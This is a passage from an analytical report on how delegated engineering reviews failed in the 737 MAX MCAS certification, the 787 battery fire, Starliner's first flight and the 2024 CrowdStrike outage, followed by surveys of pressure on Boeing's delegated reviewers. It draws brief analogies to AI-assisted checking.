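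The Special Committee wrote that the share rose as the FAA gained confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. Dostert wrote that a manager in the FAA office overseeing Boeing told the department's Inspector General that the office delegated MCAS because resources were limited and the schedule was tight. Both explanations may be true for different plans. For MCAS, the second is more specific, and it fits the Joint Review's finding that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers. If the office delegated MCAS for lack of time, the delegation does not show that anyone had judged it safe to delegate.

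### The decision not to call MCAS new

In the spring of 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to a 7 June email summarizing the meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized MCAS as a new function. They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA, agreed.

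Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training was an explicit design objective of the programme.

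Boeing denies concealing MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had expressly called it new. He added that the 2013 meeting had ended with an agreement to keep the name. The committee replied that the letter left out the rest of the record, which covered what Boeing would tell outsiders.

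Boeing is right that it disclosed the existence of MCAS. The House committee accepted this and agreed that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. What the FAA understood about MCAS matters more. The committee noted that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) found that Boeing's early briefings gave limited information. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only under limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it in more detail.

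In later briefings, Boeing described MCAS to the FAA much as those at the 2013 meeting had agreed, though none of this proves that the meeting caused the briefings. DeFazio and Larsen, the chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, later asked the Inspector General to examine why the FAA had taken no action over the plan.

Boeing had already installed a system called MCAS on the 767-C2, a military tanker. The Joint Review found important differences in the two versions' function and design, and concluded that the 737 version should have counted as novel. The shared name and earlier use could make MCAS look familiar, much as the Ariane programme trusted software that had flown before. During the MAX programme, Boeing then adapted the software, designed for high-speed turns, to a different problem at low speed. Hart asked whether poor communication had helped people overlook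 the unintended consequences.

### Ten seconds instead of four

The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to a fault of this kind within four seconds. In 2012, early in the programme, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a flight simulator. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". According to a Boeing hazard assessment, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed after so long a delay.

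The safety case depended on pilots responding in time on nearly every occasion, but a professional test pilot in a simulator had taken more than twice the assumed time. One pilot's result cannot show how long airline pilots would usually take, but airline crews would have a harder task, because they did not know about MCAS and a faulty sensor would also set off other alarms. The Joint Review considered the FAA's guidance on reaction times out of date and recommended examining how multiple alarms and the shock of a sudden fault affect pilots.

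This wrong assumption about pilots reduced the scrutiny MCAS received, which made the FAA less likely to test the assumption. Engineers rate the effect of a failure on a scale from minor to catastrophic, and more severe ratings call for stronger protection and closer review. The effects of a false activation appear moderate if pilots can correct it in four seconds, but the aircraft may be lost if they take ten. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, as the acting head of the FAA acknowledged in May 2019. The House committee thought the FAA would have scrutinized MCAS more closely if it had been classified that way.

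Boeing's discussion of cockpit warnings also concentrated on MCAS failing to activate, whereas in the crashes it activated without cause. In 2012 Boeing's engineers considered a light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. Notes from a 2014 meeting rated an MCAS failure as minor if the pilots received an indication and major if they did not. Boeing dropped the separate light and used the existing warning for speed trim failures. Although the light would not have been designed for the fault in the crashes, pilots would at least have learned from it that MCAS existed.

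Measuring pilots' reaction times remained contentious after the accidents. In a separate investigation, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that during the aircraft's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

### A redesign without a new safety analysis

On 30 March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved the low-speed version of MCAS. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told House investigators he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

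Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed worked in the group that handled pilot training, and they did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after the redesign or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. A new analysis was even more necessary because the earlier simulator result came from the old version. Boeing also did not update the affected certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw its delegated work.

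Some FAA staff knew about the MCAS redesign. The agency's test pilots in Seattle took part in flights that it affected, but they did not tell the other offices. The FAA divided its work among groups responsible for training, delegation and flight testing, and no central authority oversaw the whole certification. An FAA employee could therefore know that MCAS had become more powerful without knowing how Boeing had justified its safety.

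The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in its 2021 audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Reading the documents might not have given the FAA that understanding, because a draft FAA review after the crash found that Boeing's revisions were hard to trace and poorly explained, and that an independent reviewer could not have reviewed the safety assessment effectively on its own.

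### What the authorized representatives did not pass on

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted four instances in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, including the 2013 agreement about how to describe MCAS and the simulator test. At least four representatives knew the test result, and Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving those documents to the FAA and said that no rule required it to.

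The third instance concerned repeated activation. On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude. A representative asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. Another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. That is close to what happened to flight 610 more than two years later. Boeing made minor adjustments, decided that there was "No real requirement violation", and went ahead. The representative did not report the concern to the FAA.

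The fourth instance involved the AOA Disagree alert, which warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, because the software had made it depend on an optional display. A representative accepted a plan to postpone the correction until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so it had to work on every aircraft.

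In the 2013 and 2017 cases, a representative agreed to something that suited the company, but in 2016 a representative saw the danger and raised it with colleagues. According to the House committee, another representative had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". So Boeing's reviewers had the technical knowledge that supporters of delegation expect company engineers to have, but it stayed inside the company.

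The reply about requirements was about verification, while the representative's question about pilots was closer to validation. Even as verification, the answer was doubtful, because one of Boeing's own requirements was that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane".

The House committee acknowledged that not every instance broke FAA rules, and that representatives had no specific duty to report concerns. Boeing's procedures also discouraged them from doing so. Managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the agency's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA. The Joint Review found that this arrangement prevented free communication. According to Dostert, representatives needed permission to contact the FAA. One representative complained in a February 2016 internal email that there was "no confidence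 that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

An AI reviewer's correct report of a fault could end the same way if an engineer closed it because the fault did not violate the specification, and the developer had not agreed in advance to disclose such reports.

### Four inquiries with different mandates

The inquiries reached different conclusions partly because they had different tasks.

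| Inquiry | Task and method | Main finding | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | Technical review for the FAA by international experts, who did not have to agree | The FAA knew too little about MCAS | Its extent is not unsafe in itself if the FAA is adequately engaged |
| Special Committee, 2020 | Collaborative review of the certification process, with no mandate to find fault | The system is effective but should examine how changes interact | Part of an effective system |
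| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020 | Investigation by Democratic staff, using internal records, interviews and whistleblowers | Faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly insufficient FAA oversight | Excessive, with built-in conflicts of interest |
| Department of Transportation OIG, 2020 and 2021 | A factual timeline, then an audit with 14 recommendations | The FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS | Boeing's arrangements do not ensure adequate independence |

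House staff had the best evidence of what happened inside Boeing. They collected roughly 600,000 pages of documents from the company, the regulator, airlines and others, and held about two dozen formal interviews. Much of the evidence about the representatives comes from emails the staff found. But the staff all worked for one party, and their language is more accusatory than that of the other inquiries. The emails they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions about motive. The staff examined only Boeing's ODA, so they could not show whether other manufacturers' representatives behaved differently.

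The Joint Review had 28 members besides Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and the FAA members had not worked on the MAX certification. The team spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. Members did not have to agree, so a recommendation does not necessarily reflect the view of all of them, and no authority could weaken one by withholding its consent. The recommendations did not address whether the ODA programme was desirable in general.

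The Inspector General was independent of the FAA but relied on its cooperation. The Senate investigators wrote that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review. If they did, the review may be incomplete.

The Special Committee had the more limited purpose of collecting information and seeking improvements, and its members thought a cooperative approach helped people speak freely. It based its conclusion that the system was effective largely on the safety record of American aviation as a whole. That record is impressive, but it provides little evidence of how the system handled one unusual piece of software.

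The Special Committee also asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether Boeing would have faced closer scrutiny if it had applied for a new type certificate. The experts consistently said it would not and that the aircraft would have been no safer. Their reasoning is sound for MCAS, which was a change and therefore subject to review under either procedure. A new certificate would mainly have added a review of unchanged parts.

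The experts' answer is less convincing for the cockpit. A new design must meet the latest rules, but Boeing obtained an exception for the MAX from a rule on crew alerts. It argued that a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first, would be impractical and expensive. The House committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents. Dostert claimed that meeting the newer cockpit standards would have prevented the accidents. Nobody has demonstrated that, but the kind of certificate did affect what the pilots saw when MCAS went wrong.

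Despite these differences, the inquiries broadly agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and the Inspector General's audit says so directly. The Joint Review found that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. It also found exceptions, including newer methods of showing compliance that Boeing and the FAA had applied only in part or not at all. Boeing also departed from the process when it delivered aircraft without a working AOA Disagree alert, because those aircraft did not match their approved design.

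Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulations themselves needed fixing. Hart made a similar point more mildly, saying that as systems become more complex, rules will not cover every situation, and complying with all of them will not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

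### Was delegation the cause?

Dostert made the strongest case against delegation, arguing that it is a basic mistake to let a company regulate itself when its managers gain from meeting schedules. FAA leaders had told Congress that taking back the delegated work would require 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. Dostert replied that the agency had certified the Boeing 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with a smaller Seattle office than it had when he was writing.

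The FAA also used designees on the earlier aircraft in Dostert's comparison, and some of them worked for the manufacturer. But FAA engineers assessed each candidate, decided how much authority to grant, and spoke to the designees directly. The ODA programme gave most of these tasks to the manufacturer. Dostert therefore has a stronger case against how the FAA organized delegation at Boeing than against delegation itself.

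The Joint Review put more weight on the FAA's lack of knowledge. In a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, it said that with adequate FAA engagement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". But on the MAX, it found, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposed certification activities independently.

The order of events supports the Joint Review's emphasis. Boeing gave its limited briefings early, when the FAA still reserved the right to review MCAS, and the agency already lacked a proper understanding before it handed over the final approval. But delegation helped keep the agency uninformed, because FAA engineers had less reason to study the redesign once Boeing's representatives were responsible for the finding. The people who did study it could not easily call the FAA engineers. The Joint Review suggested that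 the agency's engineers may have lacked technical insight because they were not involved.

Members of the Joint Review thought that fully informed FAA staff reviewing MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual certification question. Such a paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. But the FAA could still have missed the problem if it had kept the review of MCAS, because its staff might not have been fully informed. Boeing's documents did not explain the system's inputs and limits well, and the FAA test pilots who knew about the redesign did not prompt a wider review. Government engineers working from the same documents could have accepted the same assumption about pilots.

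Direct reporting by the representatives would have informed the FAA more reliably. They knew about the ten-second test, the single sensor and the repeated activations, so the FAA could have learned of them without new analysis. The FAA might still not have acted. The House committee described other cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one over lightning protection on the 787.

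The best-supported explanation is that the FAA delegated the certification of MCAS without understanding the system, under an arrangement that made its misunderstanding hard to correct. Dostert pointed out that the rules then in force allowed the agency to keep any item for itself. HSToday reported that when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself.

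## Three more investigations: the 787 battery, Starliner and CrowdStrike

Ariane 501 and the 737 MAX come from different industries, but their failures could still resemble each other by chance. Three other investigations help test whether the pattern recurs. They cover battery failures on the Boeing 787 in 2013, the first orbital flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft in 2019, and a 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world. The questions in each case are who did the check, what they assumed, and what an outsider would have needed to see to find the fault.

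### The 787 battery: an assumption nobody wrote down

On 7 January 2013 cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic traced the smoke to a burning battery, which was used to start a small engine in the tail. Boeing had delivered the aircraft less than three weeks earlier. Nine days after the fire, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 shortly after take-off, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the American 787 fleet.

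The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigated the Boston fire. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells short-circuited internally and went into thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure. The runaway then spread to the other seven cells.

Boeing's safety assessment had considered an internal short circuit, but assumed that the affected cell would release smoke without starting a fire or setting off neighbouring cells. The assessment did not explicitly state this assumption or justify it. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it required protections that would keep the chance of overcharging below one in a billion flight hours.

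The main evidence for the assumption was a single test. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and the neighbouring cells warmed up, but none of the neighbours failed. The battery was a prototype that differed from the final design, and its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. The engineers also ran the test at the temperature of a typical flight rather than at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB had no documentation of them to review.

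After the fire, investigators repeated the test under other conditions. When the NTSB and the testing company UL ran it at 70°C, the runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three more tests. The runaway spread in the two where the battery was grounded and connected as on the aircraft, one at 70°C and one at 30°C, but not in the third, which used an ungrounded battery at 30°C. GS Yuasa's original result was therefore probably genuine, but it held only under mild conditions, much as the reasoning about the horizontal bias held only for Ariane 4.

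Boeing's estimate of how often a cell would fail in this way had a similar weakness. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From that record, Boeing estimated about one failure in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had two failures in its first 52,000 hours, several hundred times the predicted rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of this happening would have been well below 1 in 10,000. The NTSB accepted the statistical method as normal industry practice, but found no documented comparison of industrial and aircraft conditions. Aircraft batteries, for example, go through repeated changes of altitude, unlike the industrial ones.

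Boeing's representative at the NTSB's hearing defended the testing as state of the art, pointing out that a runaway had not spread in the nail test, in the tests of deliberate abuse, or in a 2009 laboratory incident in which one cell failed. Of these, only the nail test had directly examined whether a runaway would spread. None of the abuse tests had driven a cell into runaway, and the 2009 failure happened by accident during a test of something else.

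### Who reviewed the battery

Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa to make the battery. GS Yuasa and Thales did the tests and analyses, and Boeing approved them. Boeing's authorized representatives and the FAA's own engineers then reviewed the safety assessment, and neither group found the problem, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

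The FAA had foreseen the danger by 2007, when it issued nine special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. One required a design that would prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. But nobody had traced that condition through Boeing's assumptions and the battery's specification to a particular test. The specification did not cover how the battery should behave with one cell in runaway, so the qualification tests did not cover it either. The available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA do not record any discussion of the assumption.

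Supervision of the manufacturer was also thin, and each organization in the chain depended on the one below it. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice before the fire, and Boeing relied on those audits. The FAA did not audit the company, because it regarded the battery as a redundant system and its procedure for choosing suppliers to inspect did not select GS Yuasa.

An outsider would have needed to see the assumption stated next to a description of the nail test. The NTSB thought that if Boeing had analysed the effects of a runaway spreading, reviewers would probably have demanded more tests or a safer design. That is a judgement about how people would have reacted, but the later tests show that further testing could well have revealed that a runaway could spread.

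Besides changing the battery itself, Boeing put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, so its solution did not depend on getting the assumption right. For assumptions that might be dangerous if wrong, an engineering guideline already in use during the 787's certification had recommended showing that the design limits the harm. This approach is useful wherever a reviewer can't be sure of having found every mistake.

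### Starliner: tests in segments

NASA pays Boeing to develop Starliner, a spacecraft for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing owns the spacecraft and NASA buys flights. SpacePolicyOnline's *Loverro* explained that this arrangement gives the government less oversight than a traditional contract. NASA still decides whether its astronauts may fly.

Starliner first launched into space on 20 December 2019, without a crew. It was supposed to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter orbit, but its clock was wrong by about 11 hours. The software should have copied the time from the rocket during the final countdown, but it did so much too early. According to that clock, the time for the engine firing had long passed, so the spacecraft skipped it. Controllers commanded the firing from the ground after trouble with the radio link, but by then Starliner had used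 too much fuel to reach the space station. It landed safely in New Mexico two days later.

Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which supplied the rocket, had tested the launch software together. Their simulation stopped when the spacecraft separated from the rocket, before the wrong time could have any visible effect. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that running the test for some minutes longer would have exposed the error. A complete run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so the team had divided the flight into segments and tested each separately, without recognizing how much depended on the timer.

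Testing in segments assumes that each segment begins in the right state. If the clock goes wrong during the launch segment, a test of that segment passes because nothing has yet used the clock. A test of the next segment will also pass if engineers start it with the correct time. The error appears only when someone runs the two segments together.

### The second fault and the stand-in controller

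The timer problem prompted engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit. They found a second fault, in the sequence for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main thrusters and burns up in the atmosphere. After separation, the module fires its thrusters to move away from the crew capsule. Its propulsion controller relies on a "jet map", a list that identifies each thruster and valve. The controller needed one map for the complete spacecraft and another for the service module alone, but it had only the first. The module could therefore have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

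The controller was an existing design from another programme. Mulholland told SpaceNews that the documents defining how it connected to the rest of Starliner did not include the requirement for a second map. The qualification test should have caught the omission, but the real controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test, so engineers used an emulator, software that imitates the hardware. The emulator also lacked the correct map. If the emulator's makers worked from the same documents, they had no reason to include it.

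Like the simulators that replaced the real units on Ariane 5, the stand-in could not reveal a problem its makers did not know about. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory, where engineers ran the sequence again and saw the fault. They sent corrected software to the spacecraft about three hours before landing.

Boeing has disputed how serious the second fault was, arguing that the outcome would have depended on how hard the two sections hit each other, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing Software Errors Could Have Doomed Starliner’s Uncrewed Test Flight*. NASA thought either fault could have caused the loss of the spacecraft. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020) reported the initial findings that testing had missed both faults "despite their detectability" and that Boeing's quality processes could have caught them at many points.

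An outsider could have found the timer fault by asking where each simulation stopped. To find the jet map error, they would have needed to know that an emulator had replaced the controller, and what the emulator's makers had based it on. A list of passed tests would not have included these details.

### What NASA said about its own oversight

NASA officials accepted part of the blame. Steve Stich, who managed the agency's commercial crew programme, identified insufficient NASA oversight as one reason the software problems went unnoticed (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*). NASA had watched the other contractor, SpaceX, more closely because its way of developing software was new to the agency. Boeing used a traditional method that NASA knew well and used itself. BNN Bloomberg described it as one in which software engineers build and test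 a product and then deliver it to other teams.

The agency therefore focused on the unfamiliar method, and both faults got through the familiar one and reached orbit. A reviewer who works the same way as the developer may find the developer's process reassuring just because it is familiar.

Decisions inside the programme also rested with too few people. Brinkmann (2020), in *NASA*, quoted Doug Loverro, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, as saying "we had delegated too much authority to the software board" to approve changes and actions. The joint NASA and Boeing review eventually made 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight, and 35 concerned processes and operations, including more participants in reviews. NASA also planned to place its own staff with Boeing's software team, check whether the test environments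 were adequate, and improve its independent verification and validation.

These measures dealt with software, but Starliner's next serious trouble was mostly in other systems. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, the propulsion system failed in several ways, and NASA later placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that an independent investigation had found mistakes going back to the start of the programme, including in NASA's "oversight posture". *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by NASA's Inspector General (NASA OIG), concluded that the agency had at first been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had flown before. NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator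 training but did not use it, and such a right is of little value if the reviewer trusts the developer too much to exercise it.

### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 inputs

The third case is the closest to automated checking run by a vendor. CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the machine. The company updates the sensor's code in occasional releases and, between them, sends out smaller content files with new patterns for the sensor to look for.

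The Hacker News (2024) estimated that one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed the company's checks.

In February the company had added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a mechanism that Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file defined 21 fields for each pattern based on this template, to be compared with 21 inputs from the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 inputs.

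| Part of the system | Number it used |
|---|---|
| Definitions file | 21 fields |
| Content Validator, which checked new files against the definitions | 21 fields |
| Patterns in the tests and early updates | 21 fields, the last one a wildcard |
| Sensor code on customers' computers | 20 inputs |

The mismatch did no harm for months because field 21 held a wildcard, which matches any value, so the sensor did not need to read input 21. Then a pattern in the July file had a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 inputs. It read whatever was next in memory, treated it as the address of some text, and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

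CrowdStrike's automated tests of the template used a fixed set of 12 cases, and the engineers who chose the data by hand put a wildcard in the last field, field 21, every time. A separate stress test also missed the problem because it used a pattern that would match any possible value. The first few updates sent to customers used wildcards too and worked normally. A single test with a specific value in field 21 would have exposed the fault, which more tests of the same kind would have missed.

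The Content Validator was the last automated check before release. It compared each file with the definitions, as it was built to do, though CrowdStrike called its failure a logic error. The July file had the 21 fields that the definitions required, but the definitions described the sensor incorrectly, and no check compared them with the sensor. Because the template had already passed its tests, CrowdStrike did not also run each new pattern through the sensor's own code.

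CrowdStrike had written the definitions, the sensor, the test data, the validator and the update. The validator was software and not subject to management or deadline pressure, so protections against such pressure would have made no difference. An AI developer could end up in the same position if a model wrote both a program and its checks from one mistaken description.

### What a proof or a single test machine would have shown

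Formal proof could have helped CrowdStrike if its engineers had chosen the right property to prove. A proof that the July file matched the 21-field definition would have been valid but would not have revealed the fault. If engineers had instead tried to prove that the sensor never reads past the end of its list of inputs, whatever file it receives, they would have failed because the code did not check the length of the list. That failure would have led them to the fault.

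Someone could also write the second statement without knowing what the template is for or what future updates will contain, because no program should ever read past the end of a list. Such a specification is much easier to get right than one for a pump that may end up on a children's ward, which is a strong point in favour of AI-written proofs. CrowdStrike added the missing length check to the code on 25 July.

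A simpler check would also have worked. An outsider with the source code could have counted the inputs, and one without it could have loaded the file on an ordinary Windows computer and seen it crash. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern, releases updates in stages, and gives customers more control over when and where they receive them. Staged release, like the 787's steel enclosure, limits the damage from errors that checks miss.

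### How the cases differ

No regulator had delegated anything to CrowdStrike. Microsoft came closest to being an outside authority, because its certification programme covers each new release of the Windows sensor. The certification tests used the content files available at the time. CrowdStrike classes later files as configuration data, not code, so the July file could reach customers without a new certification. The certified sensor already contained the fault, but only a file written months later triggered it. On the 787, by contrast, the FAA reviewed the battery itself. NASA, as the customer for Starliner, was between the two. It could refuse the product but had limited rights to see how Boeing made it.

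The reviewers also failed for different reasons. On the 787, people accepted an unstated assumption supported by one weak test. Starliner's engineers ran many tests, but chose boundaries and equipment that hid the faults. CrowdStrike relied on a program that correctly applied a wrong definition. None of the three failures was caused by a reviewer who found the fault and kept it from an authority, as happened during the MAX certification. Commercial pressure may still have contributed. Mulholland insisted that his team had not taken shortcuts, but he was speaking for the company, and NASA's Inspector General later found that the agency had accepted unrealistic schedules from Boeing.

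The quality of the evidence varies too. The NTSB was independent and ran its own experiments. Boeing set up the team that investigated Starliner's first flight and invited NASA to join, although NASA also reviewed its own role. CrowdStrike investigated itself. Its report is convincing about the technical cause because it includes the contents of a crashed computer's memory, with 20 valid entries and an invalid 21st. The report is much less informative about people, and does not explain who decided to release such files without a staged rollout, or why.

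### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

Investigations follow failures, so they can show how delegated checks fail but not how often. If a company has had one serious accident, its reviewers may have caught 99 of 100 dangerous errors or only one of two, and the accident report could be identical. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many errors the reviewers faced, and companies rarely publish the ones they catch.

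Investigators could compare the predicted rate of 787 battery failures with the actual rate because airlines record flight hours. There is no similar count of the dangerous assumptions that Boeing's representatives examined, so it is impossible to calculate how often they missed one. The lack of such counts also rules out a comparison of delegated and independent review. Without a record of what independent reviewers missed, even a long list of accidents after delegated checks would not show that independent reviewers do better.

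Many missed errors never lead to an investigation. CrowdStrike's sensor had carried its fault since February, and the company might never have found it if nobody had written a specific value into field 21. Engineers found Starliner's second fault while it was in orbit only because the first, in the timer, had already spoiled the mission and prompted them to look for others. If the timer had worked, they might have discovered the second fault when the service module separated, or not at all if the module had happened to miss the capsule.

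Officials also decide which events to classify as close calls or mishaps. NASA said in 2020 that it had designated about 24 "high visibility close calls" since 2004, and Starliner's first flight joined that list after Loverro read the review team's findings. The agency took 21 months to classify the 2024 crewed flight as a serious mishap. The number of these designations depends partly on how readily managers make them, so a more candid organization can appear to have a worse record.

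## Surveys and audits of Boeing's delegated reviewers

Surveys and audits can provide some of the numbers that accident reports lack. Boeing, the FAA and government auditors have measured how many authorized representatives feel under pressure, how long complaints stay open, and how the findings of Boeing's final inspectors compare with the FAA's. These figures are better evidence of the representatives' working conditions than of the quality of their reviews.

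### What Boeing's reviewers said about pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about "undue pressure". More than 520 people answered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that 39% of them believed they had experienced it, most more than once. About 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from being both the FAA's reviewers and Boeing's technical experts. According to Business Insider, the survey material also included an acknowledgment that "conflict can occur" when employees develop a system and then certify it.

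When Congress questioned Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in October 2019, he emphasized that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Ninety percent felt comfortable raising it with their management. If the same people answered the questions about comfort and about consequences, at least 19% were comfortable raising it but worried about what would happen if they did. The fact that people know how to report pressure is therefore weak evidence that they feel safe doing so.

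The committee did not report how many people Boeing invited to take the survey, so the response rate is unknown. Boeing did not include the survey in the documents it gave Congress. An individual supplied it, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019).

Boeing ran further surveys in 2019 and 2022. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the response rates and results for both years.

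| Survey | Run by | Invited | Answered | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | unknown | over 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | about 1,000 | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | about 1,000 | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |

AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* put the share of people who perceived pressure in 2019 at 44%, but the fall by 2022 was steep on either figure. Non-response could in theory explain the fall. In 2019, about 240 people out of 1,000 reported pressure and 400 did not reply, so the true share was between 24% and 64%. In 2022 it was between 10% and 39%. These ranges overlap, but the true share could have stayed the same only if the people who did not reply were very different from those who did.

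A change in the questions is a more likely source of error. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while Integrity Lab, led by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, worked with the FAA on the questions for 2022. One 2022 result avoids this problem because people were asked directly whether interference was becoming more or less of a problem. About 49% said less, 6% said more, and the rest saw no change, which suggests a real but partial improvement.

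Fear of retaliation fell less. Soltes said around 20% of employees at any large multinational company typically report such fear, and that respondents who saw interference as an issue mostly cited examples from the past. Dostert, the former FAA engineer who had criticized his agency over the MAX, called the result terrible and said nobody should fear retaliation. Soltes's benchmark is useful for judging Boeing as an employer, but it is less reassuring about people who make findings for the FAA, because a representative who keeps quiet deprives the agency of information it depends on.

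The FAA questioned a sample of Boeing's ODA staff between the two surveys, from May to July 2021, and 35% described experiences indicating that their environment did not support independence. Ian Won, acting manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote to the company that its culture appeared to discourage open communication with the agency. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), he also objected to Boeing's organizational structure, which strongly influenced how the company appointed and managed these reviewers and what it allowed them to do.

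### What the FAA's own staff thought

After the crashes, the FAA asked MITRE, a research organization, to survey its aviation safety staff. MITRE did the work between October 2019 and February 2020. FlightGlobal reported that about 25% of 7,100 employees responded, or roughly 1,800 people.

According to the House committee, 49% of respondents believed that the FAA would not address safety concerns or incidents, and 43% said that it did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the Aircraft Certification Service, the part of the FAA most involved in delegation, 54% said that it did not delegate appropriately. Most who criticized the delegation probably meant that the FAA delegated too much, but they could also have objected to which tasks it delegated or to whom.

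Only 39% of respondents thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on safety decisions, according to Bloomberg's *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020). Among certification staff, 56% believed there was too much external influence and that it was affecting safety.

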